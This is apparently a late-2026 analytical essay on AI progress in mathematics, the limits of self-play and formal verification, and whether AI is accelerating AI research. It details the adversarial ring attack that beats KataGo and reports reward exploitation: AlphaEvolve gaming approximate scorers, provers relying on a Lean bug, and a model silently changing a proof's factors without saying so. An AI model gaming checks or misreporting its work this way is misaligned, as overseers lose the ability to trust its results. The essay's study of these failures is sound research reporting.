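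It would take a great many such events to settle which of two forecasters is better. Suppose that, on a series of separate questions, the first always says 8% and the second always says 16%, and the true probability is 16% each time. Each success doubles the odds in favour of the second forecaster, and each failure lowers them by about 9%. On average, the odds take nearly 90 questions to reach 20 to 1.

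Luck also affected the olympiad result. Christiano had warned that a gold medal was a noisy test, because some years have several problems that suit machines. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem below 4%, using a rule set in advance to identify that problem. The rule picked Problem 3 in 2024 and Problem 6 in 2025, and his low forecast was right, since no system solved either under contest conditions.

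The exact terms of the forecasts also mattered. Christiano's forecast used the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems, and some readers doubted that the 2025 results met them. After OpenAI's announcement, one market on the question rose to 93%. Another market, shown in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would resolve to yes only if the Grand Challenge or a similar prize recorded an AI winner. In late trades, a contract that would pay a dollar for yes sold for a tenth of a cent.

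### Forecasts about famous open problems

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In the eighteen months before that, several groups had estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), whose panel answered in August and September 2025, after the olympiad gold medals, the median expert gave 60% by 2040. AIgazine reports a figure of 20% by 2030. The panel's question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem, so it did not require AI to work alone.

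In April 2025, *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a question on the play-money site Manifold, stood at 24% for a solution by the end of 2028. In July, another Manifold question, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. It was the only one of these forecasts to favour the correct period. As late as June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though that question had only 17 forecasters and stricter terms, including independent work by the AI and publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

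The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even after Navier–Stokes. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", though he allowed that the obstacles might soon disappear (quoted in Willison 2025). On 12 August 2026, Howlett judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the proof, and that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 days before it. In 2026 superforecasters gave AI a 10% chance of solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

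A central estimate of 2035 puts half of the probability before that year, so forecasters may still have given 2026 some chance. Events given a 10% chance should also happen one time in ten. The direction of the revisions is stronger evidence than any single miss. In late 2025 a list of related questions beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) showed a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Within a year the estimate moved 24 years earlier, to 2035, and was still nine years too late. Good forecasters should be as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters were reacting too slowly.

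Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the Riemann proof is better evidence about AI's ability than earlier successes. Until then, he writes, you could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have chosen it afterwards to fit the result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists listed AI solutions to the Millennium problems among the warning signs they expected to see before AI took over the world. They did not predict when AI would solve these problems.

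## Where do these methods work badly?

Search and reinforcement learning work badly when answers are hard to check or attempts are hard to repeat. They can also fail when checking is easy. Go programs trained by self-play have weaknesses that a human player can exploit, and Lean accepts proofs of statements that don't match what the writer intended. Some goals, such as asking a deep mathematical question, have no automatic check. But AI systems have improved quickly even on work that people have to judge. On a set of real freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

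### Solving and checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard tasks are to solve with how hard they are to check:

- A sudoku takes a lot of trial and error to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial.
- Adding two 900-digit numbers is symmetrical, because checking the answer takes about as much work as doing the sum again.
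- A new diet takes seconds to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Wei's "verifier's rule" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result closely matches the solution's quality. It also helps if the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

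Wei supports the rule by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, which leaves few hard-to-check ones for comparison.

These methods also work badly when few attempts are possible. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, while a researcher who ran two-year diet trials one after another would finish about twenty in a career. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a test suite. DeepMind did this for AlphaProof by translating a million problems into Lean, but nobody has an equivalent for diet trials.

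### The hole in KataGo's defences

Go meets nearly all of Wei's conditions, yet self-play left a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat it. This program learned much as AlphaZero did, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

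The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The team then trained another attacker against the repaired program, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

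The ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search visits per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72%. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle.

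Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and carried it out without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The original attacker won few or no games against the defended programs, but newly trained attackers did much better. The table gives their results when the defender made 65,536 visits per move.

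| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's practice games | 56% |
| Training attackers and defenders in turn, for nine rounds | 42% |
| Replacing the network with a transformer | 78% |

KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that a new attacker still won 27% of games at this level of search against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attacker too, but another then won 56% against the May 2024 version. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

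The transformer result makes it unlikely that the older type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because KataGo practised against an opponent that was equally strong and judged positions the same way. Such an opponent would rarely try a strategy that fails against sensible play. The experiments don't prove this, because the cause could also be a more general fault of neural networks. But an AlphaZero-style program found the weakness once it had a different opponent, so the problem was probably the practice games rather than the rules that scored them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that practice against a wider range of opponents might help, as might the methods behind DeepNash, the Stratego program.

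### When Lean checks the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. For example, in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Someone might write that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n, but this is false in Lean when n = 0, because 0 − 1 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1.

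Experts make such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), and reviewed each one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed the mistakes before releasing the collection and had found no more by October.

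Faulty problem statements can make a prover look weaker or stronger than it is. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of test problems and their variants. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of a defect. These counts are not error rates, because they include several versions of the same collections and many warnings may be harmless. The team also repaired 20 problems that had been impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of these before the repair; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two.

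Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of Erdős problem 124 because that version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until then.

Newer models make far fewer translation errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 translations, nearly a quarter of the total. Feedback from Lean contributed to these errors, because the agent sometimes changed a statement's meaning when repairing its code.

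GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better without any tools. GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A further review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work, but its reviews had agreed well with human ones on earlier examples. The statements came from textbooks, and research mathematics is harder to translate. Browning and colleagues rated 30 of 207 recent papers at the highest level of difficulty, meaning that just writing the definitions in Lean would be a major research project.

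Even a correct statement and a valid Lean proof do not show that the accompanying written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a written proof that incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), with no note of the change, and Lean accepted the proof.

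The same team found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and uses a different argument. This matters to readers who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results, because Lean has not checked those results in the form the paper gives them. The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong.

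In the sciences, someone also has to check that the definitions match the world. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) gives the example of the formula ½mv² for the energy of a moving particle. Lean can prove that this energy is never negative, but not that the formula applies to a given particle. The formula fails, for instance, for particles moving close to the speed of light. The paper also notes that AI can produce in minutes an argument that takes an expert days to examine.

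### Can AI ask good questions?

Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that proof is only one part of mathematics, and not the most important. Machines have already taken over numerical calculation and much of algebra, and he expects them to take over some or all of proof. But someone has to decide what to prove. There are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that tried statements one by one would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond.

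Ord adds that a good question can contain most of the information in the answer. A conjecture states the whole theorem except for one bit, which is whether it is true. He thinks opening a new field is even more important. Nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing probability theory, but until someone did, nobody could state its questions.

Ord sees little evidence that AI can do either, but he admits there is also little evidence that it can't. Researchers have no good benchmark for deep questions and no automatic reward for training this skill. He thinks AI could acquire this skill quickly.

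AI agents may choose their work differently from people. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) replayed the history of nine joint Lean projects and asked an agent to take the next step at each point. Between 59% and 92% of the agents' changes were to items containing "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, compared with 19% of the human changes. People worked more on the densely connected results in the middle of an argument. The instruction was vague, so filling marked gaps was a reasonable response. The agents also used GPT-5.2 and other models from before the big proofs of 2026.

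Within three months of Ord's essay, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, without first showing that it could ask deep questions or open new fields. These successes don't contradict Ord, because people had supplied the questions long before. The Riemann proof also relied on fields that people had built. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

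The reply makes Ord's argument matter less in practice. Mathematicians have a large stock of good questions, and AI can make a lot of progress by answering them. A long proof also needs intermediate claims, so a system that finds one has already come up with smaller questions of its own. Until people understand the Riemann proof, it is hard to judge whether any of its intermediate claims amounts to a deep new idea.

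That may take a while. Alpöge has since called the figure of 250,000 pages for a written version a joke, but the real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Masullo's human-written draft is far shorter, but Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Anthropic shortened the Lean proof within days, which fits Wei's rule. A program can count the lines and Lean can check that the shorter proof is still correct, but neither can measure how well a proof explains why the theorem is true. Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

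### Is the limit moving?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on work that people have to judge. It gives them real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The highest score was 2.5% at first. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

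Progress has therefore been rapid even without an automatic check. Skills that models learned on checkable tasks such as programming may carry over to other work, or developers may have found better ways to grade such work during training. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Freelance projects are also easier to judge than a diet or a new field of mathematics, because each has a client's brief and a finished product that can be compared with a professional's.

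In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, propose a more general solution. They argue that imitating human data can't take AI much beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. A health assistant might use a person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor might use exam results. People can supply rewards too, as long as they judge the consequences, for example by tasting a cake rather than just reading its recipe. The user's feedback would also adjust which measurements count towards the goal.

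The main objection is that a measurement can improve while the thing people care about gets worse. An assistant rewarded for step counts might push an injured person to keep walking. This problem already occurs with much stricter checks. AlphaEvolve exploited approximate scoring programs, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let some unfinished proofs appear complete. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

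Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward when they see signs of trouble. This works only if they notice in time, and Go players had used KataGo for about three years before anyone reported the ring attack. Rewards from the world also don't make attempts any faster. Silver and Sutton accept that new drugs will still need trials, which take time, and they count the delay as a safety advantage because it slows the AI's progress.

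## What do these results say about the pace of AI research itself?

AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Informed people disagree about whether this will lead to a much larger acceleration, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. This debate is older than today's language models, and AlphaGo Zero revived it in 2017.

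### The 2017 argument over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long debated whether AI might go "foom", meaning that one project's AI would improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was likely. Hanson expected AI to depend on a lot of knowledge about each field and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single project would get far ahead.

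Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, yet it played better than the versions that had started from human games. It also had a simpler design than those versions, and it came from one laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than humans, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

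Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had several, such as methods for sorting lists, that did their jobs better than any person, and together they had not produced anything like human ability. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is most of the work. Hanson was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, and success at a single game was little evidence that one could. He thought the best evidence would be how complicated the most capable broad systems turned out to be.

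By Hanson's own test, Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about design. One general kind of neural network can now write programs, prove theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But language models learned from a huge amount of human text, so accumulated human knowledge mattered far more for them than it did in Go. Large leads have also been hard to keep. Within two years KataGo had cut the computation needed for self-play training by a factor of about fifty, and in November 2026 OpenAI had the higher score on one of the two ARC-AGI-3 setups and Anthropic had the higher score on the other.

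AlphaGo Zero trained in only three days because DeepMind could run many games in parallel and the rules determined each result immediately. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games would have taken more than twelve years if it had played them one after another. AI research would speed up in the same way only if its experiments could run in parallel as easily and give results as quickly.

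### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is close enough to mathematics for the same thing to happen there. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. His argument has five main steps:

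1. AI now solves hard mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. It does best on well-defined problems.
2. This ability is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures may be worth little to them. An AI company wants training methods that produce better models, whether or not anyone knows why they work.
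3. AI research has many discoveries within easy reach of a persistent researcher.
4. Researchers can measure whether a new method works.
5. Improvements in learning methods are general, so an AI that was good mainly at AI research could soon produce one that was good at everything else.

Ord's point about deep questions matters less here, Patel argues, because recent progress in neural networks has not needed much new theory.

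The record in mathematics supports the first step, but AI could fail often there without losing much. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems it received, and its attempts on the rest used up only computing time. Testing 4,000 ideas for training language models would take far more computing, because each test involves training a model. Tests on small models take less, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

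For the third step, Patel uses the example of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its main component, attention, gives a network direct access to distant parts of a text, and many researchers already knew about it. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He may be right, but this is easier to say in hindsight, when everyone knows which combination of ideas worked. Overlooked discoveries would also boost AI only temporarily, unless finding them led to more discoveries.

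### Can AI research be measured?

Step four has drawn the most interesting objection. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, quotes Cindy Wu, who argues that turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, and lists several:

- how well a model predicts text it has not seen
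- how quickly it masters a new video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- whether an AI that had learned only from texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity

The first measure is precise and quick to calculate, but Mowshowitz points out that it covers only pretraining, which leaves out at least half the picture. The general relativity test would be much more revealing, but a company would have to train a special model to run it. The video game test already exists as ARC-AGI-3. The best models now do very well on it, but Patel says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, so a model can score well on such measures and still lack ordinary skills.

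Wu also doubts that AI can simply automate the production of better training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. This work takes no expertise outside machine learning, which makes it more plausible that AI could do it. The study doesn't cover the data used in reinforcement learning, which has contributed much of the recent progress.

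The fifth step has good historical support. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images and almost every kind of text. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models now help with many other tasks. The rise in scores on freelance projects fits this pattern.

### What happens when only half the work gets faster

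Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent writing code and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 days and the project takes 55, so the project is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the experiments would still take 50 days, so the project would be at most twice as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

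Anthropic has run into the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, people could not review it fast enough. Anthropic's engineers were each adding eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

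AlphaEvolve's work inside Google shows how a large improvement to one part of a process can produce only a small improvement overall. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If the calculation ran at 1.23 times its old speed, it took about 19% less time, so it must originally have made up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

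These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they barely affect the pace of research. A company that doubles its computing every year adds 0.7% in under four days. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so the results do show a model helping to train its successor. The models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones AlphaEvolve used.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment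 but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on tests, to compare the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
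| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's scores before October 2025 were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The main estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models.

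METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the main estimate, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds about 0.7 years of progress per year, and other factors add about 0.2.

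Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the removed material included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

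The estimate applies to tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of the tests. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too.

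Anthropic's safety policy defines acceleration as "dramatic" when progress is at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it might soon meet this definition. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

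### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI does. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated its automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, where AI leads, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. No work reached level 5, full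 autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

The rise since February is too large to dismiss, even though Claude rated its own contribution. But the figure measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from the work that AI helps with but doesn't lead.

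OpenAI's researchers also now use far more AI. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the heaviest 10% of users went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This spending indicates how much the company expects to gain from the agents, but it doesn't measure what they produced.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

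Researchers would have to speed up by much more than two times to double the overall pace. Cotra works this out in three stages.

Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two thirds of the old total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause.

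Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing for experiments)

With the same amount of computing, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more work. Cotra roughly guesses that, after several months of faster progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast, while Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which helps more than hiring nine extra colleagues for each one, because large teams spend a lot of time coordinating.

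The square root makes Cotra's model more optimistic about acceleration than the earlier example in which half the work was waiting for experiments.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Research overall, if experiments take a fixed half of the time | Research overall, in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
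| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited |

Cotra's model assumes that researchers with more time can make up for scarce computing, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run, while the other column assumes they can't. Today's figures don't settle which is more realistic, because the two predictions are still close. If the staff's estimate of twelve is right, Cotra's model puts discovery at 3.5 times the old rate, and a fixed bottleneck that takes up a quarter of the time, instead of half, puts it at 3.2 times. The bottleneck would eventually limit the speed-up to fourfold, while Cotra's model has no limit.

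### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and author Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger for that to happen. In a simplified version of the idea, each gain in AI speeds up research, which produces a further gain. If each further gain is 20% of the one before, an initial improvement of 10 points grows to 10 + 2 + 0.4 + …, or 12.5 points in total. If it is 10%, the total is about 11.1. The total grows without limit only if each gain produces another at least as large.

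Naam's reasons include that real research is harder than benchmarks, that companies already need exponentially growing resources to maintain their pace, and that ideas get harder to find. The history of matrix multiplication partly supports the last reason, since decades of work on the laser method barely lowered the bound on the exponent. But OpenAI's models then avoided these diminishing returns by finding a different approach. Nobody can know in advance how many more such approaches remain to be found in AI research.

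Naam wrote in September that the data showed no sign of acceleration. METR's report came out less than six weeks later and contradicts this, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute his main claim, because a company can double its pace once without the pace continuing to rise. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

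Other writers treat the quality of AI's engineering work as the main sign of what is coming. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list four conditions for self-improvement to be near:

- AI writes better code every few months.
- It moves from narrow tasks to open-ended ones.
- Engineers hand over more work without losing quality.
- Researchers and outside evaluators judge AI's work to be better than that of the best human programmers.

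All four could come true without research speeding up much, if companies lacked the computing to test what AI produced.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely rapid acceleration was, and some saw AI as a mundane extension of existing research software. Forecasts made in late 2026 give much earlier dates on average than those of previous years, but they still differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November. Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

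| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
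| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The thirteen-year gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates the disagreement, because full automation is harder to achieve than replacing AI researchers. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates differ by a factor of two or three for the one event they both estimated.

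Erdil traces this difference to what he calls the software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company has a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data from the outside world. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently to develop still better AI, and the cycle continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects AI's present limitations, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

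AlphaGo Zero's results don't show whether AI can keep speeding up research by larger amounts without more computing power, because it could play practice games quickly and the rules of Go never changed. METR's estimate doesn't show this either, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the year METR studied. A direct test would hold computing power fixed and measure whether each new generation of AI still speeds up research by more than the last.
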